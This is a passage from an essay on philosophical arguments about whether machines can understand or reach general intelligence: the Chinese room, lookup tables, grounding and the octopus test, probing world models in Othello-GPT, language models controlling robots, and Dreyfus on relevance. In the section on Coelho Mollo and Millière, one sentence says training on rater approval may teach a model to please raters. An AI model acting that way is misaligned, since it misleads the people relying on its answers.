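2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

A rule in the room might require the man to hand back one Chinese character when he receives another. He can follow it without knowing whether the character he received means rain or rice. Searle uses the room to support the claim that syntax is not sufficient for content, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

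The words "by themselves" leave room for machines that think. Searle counts brains among these machines, and he thinks they produce meaning through their chemistry and physical structure. He thinks that whether other materials could do the same is an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

Several critics reply that a running computer is more than syntax. Chalmers parodies the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is confusing the written recipe with the baking. Likewise, a program does nothing until a computer runs it, and the running computer is a physical system whose parts affect one another and, through screens and motors, the world outside.

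Searle had an answer to this in 1980. The same program can run on silicon or on water pipes, so anything else the silicon does is not part of what the program contributes. The parody shows only that running a program might produce meaning.

Whether the Chinese room argument limits what machines can do depends on what meaning is. Some philosophers think a state gets its meaning from its links to other states, so that one stands for "kiwi" because it is linked to those for "bird" and "flightless". If so, a program could supply meaning by itself, and Searle is wrong that syntax is not enough for meaning. Others think the state must have causal links to actual kiwis. In that case Searle is right that a program is not enough, but a computer with the right links to the world could still have meaning. Searle accepts neither theory.

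### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The most common reply to Searle is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers this systems reply by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The man now contains the whole system, yet he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands too, since we can also describe digestion as information processing.

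Searle's answer that he could memorise the program and still not understand Chinese assumes that nothing in a person's head can understand Chinese unless the person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that parts of the brain may solve equations that enable people to catch cricket balls, though those people do not understand the equations. Another philosopher, David Cole, points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will not describe Searle, whose memories and beliefs play no part in producing it. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle. On this argument, Searle could fail to understand Chinese while something else in his head understands it. But the argument is not evidence that a second mind exists,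 since a novelist can also write such replies for a character who has no mind.

The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a camera and limbs, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he does not know this and keeps matching symbols by their shapes. Jerry Fodor, who thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs, answered that Searle had shown only that a little man shuffling symbols is the wrong sort of connection, which does not mean that every sort is wrong. Searle could fairly point out that the robot reply concedes part of his case, because it requires more than a program.

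In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close valves until the Chinese answers come out. He thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He says the program copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce meaning.

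The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland distrust this kind of intuition. Someone who waved a magnet in a dark room and saw no light might wrongly conclude that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. People's sense of what water pipes could do on the scale of a brain may be no more reliable.

To illustrate what Searle's view seems to imply, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing the cells of someone's brain, one by one, with chips that responded to every input just as the cells had. On Searle's view, the patient would probably go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Many of Searle's critics find this hard to believe, but even if it is true, the loss of meaning would not make the patient's conversation any worse.

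### Computation and the observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle later questioned his 1980 assumption that computers follow syntactic rules as a plain matter of fact. Alan Turing had defined computation by operations on 0s and 1s, but a computer physically contains only states, such as two levels of voltage, that engineers treat as 0 and 1. Water pipes would also work, as would cats straining at their leashes to pull gates open, an example from the philosopher Ned Block. Searle argues that carburettors are different because people define them by a physical effect, and nobody claims that one could make a carburettor out of pigeons. He concludes that something is a computer only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols, and not because of its physics alone.

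Searle even held that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Chalmers, Block and others object that a computer must also be disposed to respond correctly in circumstances that never arise. If a typist who pressed J had pressed K instead, WordStar would have put a K on the screen, but nothing similar is true of the wall. Searle allows that a tighter definition could probably exclude walls, but thinks computation would still depend on an observer.

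Preston's narrower version of this claim concerns the engineers' original assignment of 0 and 1, which is arbitrary in that it could equally well have been reversed. According to Preston, the Chinese room argument is meant to show that computation is not enough for a mind, while the later argument is meant to show that it is not necessary either, because the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense.

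Searle's later argument, like his earlier one, sets no limit on what a machine can output. If engineers rewrote a computer's manual so that high voltage counted as 0 and low voltage as 1, the same keys would still put the same letters on the screen. If Searle is right, whether the machine is computing depends on how people interpret it, but its voltages and their effects do not.

In the same lecture, Searle makes a concession that helps the forecasters. He says that a digital computer could obviously simulate the brain's operations, in the sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. This nearly grants the premise about emulation in Chalmers's argument, which Dreyfus and Penrose reject. Searle would add that a simulation is not the real thing, and a simulated storm does not get anyone wet. But if a simulated accountant adds up a column of figures correctly, a client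 can use the total. Searle's concession concerns what is possible in principle, and he does not claim that anyone will simulate a brain in enough detail, or quickly enough, for this to be useful.

### Dennett on where human meaning comes from

Dennett holds that all meaning is derived. He traces human meaning to natural selection, which plays the same role for people as the owner's purposes play for the drinks machine. Evolution in effect shaped people as survival machines for their genes, and a state inside a person is about something because of how it helps that person survive. For example, signals from the inner ear are about which way up the head is because of how the body uses them. The genes themselves neither mean nor understand anything. In Dennett's view, this history explains all the meaning people have, so there is no need for a further, intrinsic kind.

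One weakness of this comparison is that the drinks machine gets its meaning from people who already mean something, whereas natural selection has no meaning to pass on. A defender of intrinsic meaning could accept Dennett's whole history as an account of how intrinsic meaning arose. The dispute would then be partly about terminology. But the defender would also have to explain why selection among organisms can produce intrinsic meaning and training a machine cannot, given that both processes keep what works and discard what does not.

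Dennett does think the room's speed matters to intelligence. A man who looks up rules by hand would take extremely long to produce each answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett argued in 1987 that a creature too slow to work out what matters in its surroundings, and so to fend for itself, is not intelligent in practice. He also thought it unlikely, as an empirical matter, that anything but a brain could run the right sort of program. Unlike Searle's claim, this one is about what machines can do. But the obstacle would be the hardware, and a faster computer reduces it without acquiring any more meaning.

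### Why perfect answers matter

Searle's argument requires the Chinese answers to be good. If the man gave nonsensical answers, a critic could say that a better program would understand. Searle supposes that the answers could not be better, so the lack of understanding does not depend on their quality. The argument therefore cannot show that a machine's answers will be worse than a person's. Searle derives no contradiction from supposing that a program answers perfectly, and concludes only that its success would not amount to understanding.

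Searle's argument supposes a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker, but this is not evidence that such a program can exist. In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because such a program was so far beyond the technology of the day as to be science fiction. Chatbots have since made the idea much less fanciful. People learned this by building them, and Searle's argument gave no reason to expect that they would succeed or fail.

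A critic who wants to argue for a limit on performance therefore still needs the bridge premise, which here is that understanding does something for people that no program could do by other means. Searle thinks understanding does something, since he relies on it to answer the questions about the English stories. But in the Chinese case he gives equally good answers without it. Similarly, kidneys filter blood, but dialysis machines can filter it too.

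Understanding plausibly affects what creatures do, since natural selection could not have favoured it otherwise. But it does not follow that machines without understanding cannot produce the same behaviour. Selection could have favoured understanding because it was one good way to produce useful behaviour, even if there are other ways that evolution never found.

### How forecasters reply to Searle

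People who expect superintelligence mostly set the Chinese room aside instead of trying to refute it. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong and that a system which duplicated the brain's internal computational structure would have a mind, but his argument for superintelligence does not depend on this. He stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, and says the conclusion is still "strong enough to be interesting" because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent.

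In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds to the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who had suggested that intelligence requires understanding and is not just information processing. He answers that his argument for a singularity still holds if we equate intelligence with understanding. The possibility of emulating the brain, and the fact that evolution produced understanding, would then be reasons to expect machines that understand as well as people do. Those machines could build others that understand more.

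This version is more vulnerable to Searle's objection, because anyone who thinks a simulated brain understands nothing will deny that emulation leads to understanding. The argument from evolution does better, since Searle allows that people might build something with the brain's causal powers, but the argument then supports no forecast about ordinary computers. Chalmers can defend claims about machines' behaviour against Searle more easily than claims about their understanding.

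Bostrom comments briefly on the question twice in *Superintelligence*, and MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes both remarks. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) He calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In an endnote, he says he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He believes, against Searle, that it could, but considers the matter irrelevant to the book's concerns.

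In a review of the book, Searle argued that Deep Blue did not literally play chess when it beat Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI replies by imagining that you are trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue may crush you. You would want to know how good Deep Blue is at bringing about the positions it selects, and you would not care whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

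Legg and Hutter care about understanding only if it affects performance. They go a little further than Bostrom by saying that it isn't even clear to them how to define an understanding that has no measurable effects. This is hard to accept, because Searle can define the difference from his own case, since he knows what it is like to follow the English stories and not to follow the Chinese ones. But Legg and Hutter don't need this claim about definition, because Searle has granted that the room achieves as much as a speaker does.

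Searle's argument rules out only tasks that a machine could leave undone without changing any answer, diagnosis, design or proof. Understanding a story may be such a task, separate from answering questions about it. If AGI means doing nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, a machine without understanding would then leave some of them undone. Forecasters who predict that machines will do every job better and more cheaply could accept this without changing their predicted dates.

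### A theory that separates experience from ability

Someone who accepts integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, can deny that computers have intrinsic meaning and still accept that they could be highly intelligent. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that the system as a whole has effects on itself beyond those of its parts taken separately. The meaning of an experience lies in this structure of causes and effects, so a system without experience has no meaning of its own. The amount of this structure depends on the system's physical wiring rather than its program, so Tononi and other defenders hold that an ordinary digital computer would have next to no experience even if it simulated a human brain.

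Two circuits with the same ability can differ in integrated information. Suppose a circuit receives eight signals, each a 0 or a 1, and has to report whether the number of 1s is odd. One design keeps a running answer, which it feeds back into itself and updates with each new signal. Another has eight copies of the updating part in a row, one for each signal, and each passes its result to the next. The two designs give the same report for all 256 possible series of signals. But the theory assigns no integrated information to the row, because nothing in it flows back, whereas a system with feedback can have some. In principle, engineers could unroll any network this way if it runs for a limited number of steps, though the unrolled version might be far larger.

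Critics of the theory regard this as a defect, since no test of behaviour could tell which of two such systems was conscious. The theory remains controversial, but one can see that the position is consistent without accepting the theory. Someone who does accept it cannot infer from a computer's lack of experience that it will do worse than a person, because the theory allows systems with and without experience to do the same things.

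### The lookup table

Another objection is that a performance definition describes something other than intelligence. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that could carry on any conversation by looking up replies in an enormous table. Programmers would have written a sensible reply in advance for everything a person might type. Block argued that the machine would pass any test of conversation without being intelligent.

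The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived the objection in February 2026, in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about a *Nature* article which argued that AGI had already arrived. Maudlin wrote that a large enough lookup table could handle any task with typed inputs and outputs, but that nobody would call it at all intelligent. Only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. So intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

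A calculation shows how large the table would have to be. Suppose that the person types a single message of exactly 20 words, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible messages is

$$50{,}000^{20} = (5 \times 10^{4})^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 10^{94}$$

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about a hundred trillion entries. The right reply also depends on earlier messages, so if the person sends a second message of the same length, the table needs about 10¹⁸⁸ entries.

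Most of those messages would be gibberish, which the programmers could leave out. But even if, on average, only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ messages of 20 words. At one reply a second, the programmers would need more than three trillion years to write the answers, and there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of five such messages.

Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but says that its size does not matter because his point is conceptual. If an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, then producing it is not the same as being intelligent. This is a strong objection to defining the ordinary word "intelligence" by behaviour, since many people who learned that a correspondent they thought brilliant was a table would stop calling it intelligent.

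Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table would count as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, just as a clever algorithm would. They use "intelligence" as a technical term for that success, and someone who dislikes the usage can substitute "general competence" without changing the forecasts. If someone could build the table, it would do any work that people do by typing, and the people who had been paid for that work would lose it just as surely as they would to a thinking machine.

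The size of the table does answer a different objection, that an actual AI system might be nothing more than Block's machine. No system that fits in a data centre can hold a separate, prepared reply to everything people might type. A system that replies sensibly to a great many messages nobody anticipated must work out its replies from something much more compact than a list of replies. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and the *Nature* article disagree about. The table cannot settle that disagreement, because a language model does not produce its answers in the way that made the table seem obviously stupid.

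## Whether words without experience of the world can support general ability

Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect, so a machine's actual performance can neither confirm nor refute his argument. Critics who say that machines lack grounding make a claim that is easier to test. They expect a system that has had contact only with words, and not with the things they stand for, to make mistakes that people would not, and some of them have specified which mistakes.

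### How words get tied to things

Harnad, who compared a purely symbolic system to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, also proposed a way for symbols to gain meaning. A child learns to tell horses from other animals by looking at them while people correct her mistakes, and attaches the word "horse" to what she can now pick out. She learns "stripes" the same way. Someone can then tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she will recognise the first one she sees. She learns "zebra" from words alone, but only because she has already tied "horse" and "stripes" to things she has seen.

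Only some words need to be learned from direct experience of the world. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad asks the chatbot about the smallest set of such words that would let someone learn the rest from definitions. If you draw an arrow from each word in a dictionary to every word in its definition, some arrows form loops, as when "up" is defined as "the opposite of down" and "down" as "the opposite of up". These definitions don't help someone who knows neither word, but someone who learns either one from experience can then understand the other. Harnad's "MinSet" is the smallest set that includes at least one word from every loop. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) found that it makes up about 1 per cent of a dictionary.

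Harnad thinks that neural networks might learn the categories these words name if they had senses to learn from. But he thinks a robot as capable as a person must start with its senses and add language afterwards. Language models are trained in the opposite order, starting with language.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into an argument about language models. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

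1. A language model learns only from form, such as the letters in a text.
2. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn this relation.
4. So a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

The argument applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as pictures.

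Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which they support with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict what one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

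Bender and Koller think that the octopus could do this undetected in small talk. But suppose an islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how to improve it. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot build the catapult or work out what would go wrong. It might reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply usually followed similar messages. Then a bear chases the islander, who has only some sticks, and she asks what to do. Bender and Koller say the octopus has nothing useful to offer her.

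They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and its continuations would not have helped anyone escape a bear. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" with "eight". They argued that no language model that learns from text alone could do this sum.

### What later models did with such prompts

The prediction about arithmetic failed within months. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 but still learned only by predicting text. When shown a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's tests right, and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

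GPT-3 also did better than GPT-2 at common sense. The psychologist Gary Marcus had published a list of GPT-2's mistakes to show that it didn't understand what it was saying. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 handled all the same examples well.

New failures were still easy to find. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) recounts how the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. It answered that there was nothing to worry about, because "spiral stairs curve outwards". When Smith repeated the question, the replies included one no, one yes, and a question about whether he had a TV. Smith concluded that such systems do not know what any of the words mean. That summer, another group tried a newer version on 80 common-sense prompts, most of them left over from a 2020 test. *Experiments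 in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports fewer bizarre answers and subtler mistakes.

Current chatbots have no trouble with the stairs or the bear. Their advice even accounts for the species, since people should generally fight back against a black bear but play dead if a grizzly attacks. In later lectures, Bender has nevertheless continued to cite the distinction between form and meaning as the reason language models don't "understand".

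Bender can fairly say that the octopus listened to only two people, while GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words, some of them about bears. Nobody could learn how to handle bears from messages that never mention them. But this defence weakens her argument considerably, because if enough text supplies useful advice about almost any emergency, the lack of grounding will show only in situations unlike anything people have written about, which are much rarer than the story suggests.

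The success of current chatbots is also weaker evidence than GPT-3's was about what models can learn from text alone. Developers now train models on images as well as text, run the code the models write to see whether it works, and adjust the models using people's ratings. A critic could say the models improved because they got some of the grounding they had lacked.

### LeCun's argument from what language leaves out

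In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that a system trained only on language will have a shallow understanding and will not approximate human intelligence, however long it trains. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Browning and LeCun reason that language conveys only a limited part of what people know. People can speak briefly because listeners already know how objects behave, and much of that knowledge is never put into words. This argument does not rely on a theory of meaning.

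LeCun has since compared the amount of data used to train a large language model with the amount a young child takes in through sight. A model might train on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second.

$$\text{text: } 3 \times 10^{13} \times 3 \approx 0.9 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

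$$\text{sight: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

On these figures, a small child has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from its training text, even though no one could read that much text in a thousand lifetimes.

The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, but it gives little evidence about which source teaches more. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, whereas people write things down partly because they are worth knowing. Children who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data LeCun counts, yet they grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. They still have touch, hearing and the use of their bodies, so their case counts against the importance of sight but not of experience in general.

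Nguyen mentions LeCun's remark that AI systems are not as smart as a household cat, because they cannot plan or reason well and do not understand the world. This no longer holds up as a general claim, although cats are still better at some physical tasks, such as jumping onto a shelf. Language models now complete software tasks that take human experts hours and require a lot of planning.

In 2025 LeCun was still saying that bigger language models would not lead to human-level AI. He left Meta at the end of the year to found AMI Labs, and in 2026 the company is working on "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will develop. LeCun expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, but he disagrees with the other laboratories about how to build them.

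### Whether text can carry meaning anyway

Several replies to Bender and Koller deny that a system must experience things for its words to have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus story assumes that meaning depends on reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Many meaningful words pick out nothing. People can think about a perpetual motion machine, and can say where a king of San Francisco would live if there were one. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on what stamps look like, because people would recognise a stamp made of glass or one that existed only online. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

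According to conceptual role theory in philosophy, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. The computer scientist Christopher Manning also rejects the idea that meaning needs referents. In a magazine profile of Bender quoted in *Uncle Noam got it wrong in New York* (2023), he calls that idea a "standard 20th-century philosophy-of-language position".

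Colour is a good test because a model trained only on text never sees it. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that one such model recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to each other. Other models, given a few examples that tied words to actual colours, could align their whole arrangement of colours with the real one. This fits Harnad's finding about dictionaries, since a model that already has the relations between words may need direct contact with only a few things to ground the rest.

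But text can also mislead. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared people's answers about the colours of 521 common objects with those of language models. The models' answers were closer to the colours mentioned in text than to the colours people see. Writers rarely say that a banana is yellow, so text overrepresents unusual colours. Models also trained on images did better. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this finding, because they treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and they concede that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like.

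Other philosophers accept that words need reference but think that a language model can inherit it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the history of a model's training text, which leads back through its writers to actual elms, may be enough for the model's word "elm" to refer to them too.

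Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give a similar account of systems that do not produce sentences. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and she wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever think it is one because of the network's history, in which it learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. No single calculation could make it one, since the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films if its designers had trained it on different data. They think existing theories that appeal to history in this way fit human beings too closely, and that philosophers need to adapt them before applying them to machines.

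If these accounts are right, the octopus's word "coconut" did refer to coconuts, but that would not help the islander. Putnam could refer to elms and still bring back beech if sent for elm logs, and SmartCredit's score could be about Lucie's creditworthiness and still be wrong. Inherited reference is a reply to the claim that machines' words mean nothing, but it gives no reason to expect machines to be good at anything.

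Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, which focuses on what training rewards, has more to do with ability. If people mark a model down for false answers, training strengthens the internal states that help it get facts right. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, much as the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive. The feedback that ties the states to facts should also make the model's answers more accurate. But raters can reward only what looks true to them, so training may also strengthen states that help the model please raters.

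### Looking inside models for a model of the world

Researchers can also check what a network has learned about the source of its data. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc changes colour when an opponent traps it. The network received only lists of moves, each one the name of a square, much as the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment receives only the messages between two people. The lists included no description of the board or of discs changing colour.

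After training on 20 million random games of Othello, the model Othello-GPT named an illegal move about 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory could not explain this. A second copy was trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on games that did begin with that move was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the position on the board from the first network's internal activity. The probe got the state of a square wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent when the first network was untrained. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to change a disc in the position it represented. The network then mostly predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, getting an average of 0.12 squares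 wrong, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left alone.

Later work supports this result. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network represents discs as "my discs" and "my opponent's discs" instead of black and white, and that a much simpler probe using these categories can read the board with about 99 per cent accuracy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

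Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position almost perfectly. The planets moved according to Newton's law, on which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and their distance apart:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

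Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. Tripling the distance makes the force one-ninth as strong. If the network had found this law, a little extra training should have taught it to predict forces, but it predicted them badly. The formula that best fitted its predictions was meaningless, and it was different for each sample of solar systems. Leading language models of the time did no better at predicting forces from a few examples, though any of them could have reproduced Newton's law.

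The same researchers returned to Othello. When networks had to reconstruct the whole board, they often got discs wrong but in ways that left the same moves legal, so they had learned little beyond what they needed to identify legal moves.

This is a problem for anyone who infers general ability from good predictions, but it may depend on how people build the network. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues repeated the planet experiment with a few general changes. Their network treated positions as continuous quantities and trained on slightly noisy data, and it learned to model orbits as ellipses. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, so that it could not fit a curve to the whole path, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

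All of these networks learned only from symbols. Some recovered the process behind the symbols and others found shortcuts, so the third premise of the octopus argument does not hold for every system that learns from form.

### Cameras, hands and practice

Researchers have been connecting language models to robots since at least 2022, but the models became much better at controlling them in 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included putting a box on a shelf, adding a number on an abacus, and playing the winning move on a chessboard. A model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

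OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time with the abacus, with a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package out of place. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

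Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had Astra use a two-armed robot to attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for the version released two months earlier. It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before in these tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

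These results count against Harnad's view that a capable robot must learn from its senses first. Astra learned much of what it knows from text, and five practice runs were enough for it to do several new physical tasks reliably. The test is imperfect because such models also train on images, and because the results depend heavily on how people connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. People also balance mostly by using parts of the nervous system that have nothing to do with language.

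The failures with dishes and laundry probably have little to do with words. A model that drops a plate can still explain what a plate is, where it goes and why it broke. It lacks control of its hands and sometimes accurate vision. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), visual errors accounted for most of the leading models' wrong answers. Browning and LeCun would say that these skills are the knowledge language leaves out, and they have a good case.

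Developers can supply some of that knowledge by other means. One engineer who designed a set of tests for humanoid robots expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says that robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. The robots learn by having a person steer them through a task hundreds of times. Specialised systems have also started to do factory work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This was a proof of concept on a narrow job, and it does not show that the same robot could empty a stranger's dishwasher.

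Robots matter more to some forecasts than to others. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without doing any physical work, but the machines that Grace and colleagues asked about would also have to do physical tasks such as laundry. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models are slow to choose each movement and may be less reliable than conventional robots, which matters where a mistake could hurt someone. If physical skill remains hard to learn, or the data for it remain expensive to collect, forecasts that include physical work could be many years too early even if those that leave it out are right.

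The arguments from grounding made by Bender and Koller and by Browning and LeCun are about learning from text alone. Even if both are right, AGI could still come from systems that also learn from pictures, practice and correction, which is how developers already train their best models. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that these other sources cannot supply what text lacks. Searle's objection that signals from a robot's camera are only more symbols gives no reason to predict that the machine will fail, because the robot he imagines behaves exactly as if it understood.

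## Whether only living things can tell what matters in a new situation

A robot with good cameras and hands still has to work out which things around it matter to its task. Some critics think no machine will ever do this reliably in unfamiliar situations, because nothing matters to a machine. If they are right, computers will not reach AGI, since almost every human job involves telling what is relevant. The performance of actual machines can count for or against this view, as it can with the arguments from grounding.

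### Dreyfus and the frame problem

In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot works out that pulling the wagon outside will bring the battery out, and does so, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this information but did not infer that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through them, just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can label side effects as relevant or irrelevant. It stands outside the room, labelling thousands of them irrelevant, until the bomb goes off.

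The story illustrates a broad version of the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to represent actions in formal logic, and found that they had to state everything an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Logicians later found workable solutions to this narrow problem, such as having a program assume that things stay the same unless it has information to the contrary. But the robot cannot determine from that assumption which changes deserve its attention, whereas a person notices the bomb without considering the walls.

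Dreyfus had been making a similar objection since 1965. He argued that people see what is relevant because they are already involved in a situation, with bodies, skills and concerns, and that nobody could write all this down as facts and rules.

Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based AI of his time. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The Cyc project began entering common sense into a computer by hand in 1984, and millions of entries later it still fell far short of an ordinary person's. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, credit Dreyfus with seeing that this approach was bound to fail, because explicit logic is only the end product of a tiny part of what the mind does.

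Dreyfus was wrong about what computers would do by other means. He thought that expert chess players "zero in" on a promising part of the board, and doubted that a program could match them by counting out moves. In 1967 he lost to a chess program, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus also listed translation and the recognition of distorted patterns among the activities beyond digital computers. Phones now do both, using networks that learn from examples rather than the rules written by people that Dreyfus was attacking. A defender could point to that difference, and Dreyfus was right about the rules, but his claim about digital computers was wrong because the networks run on them too.

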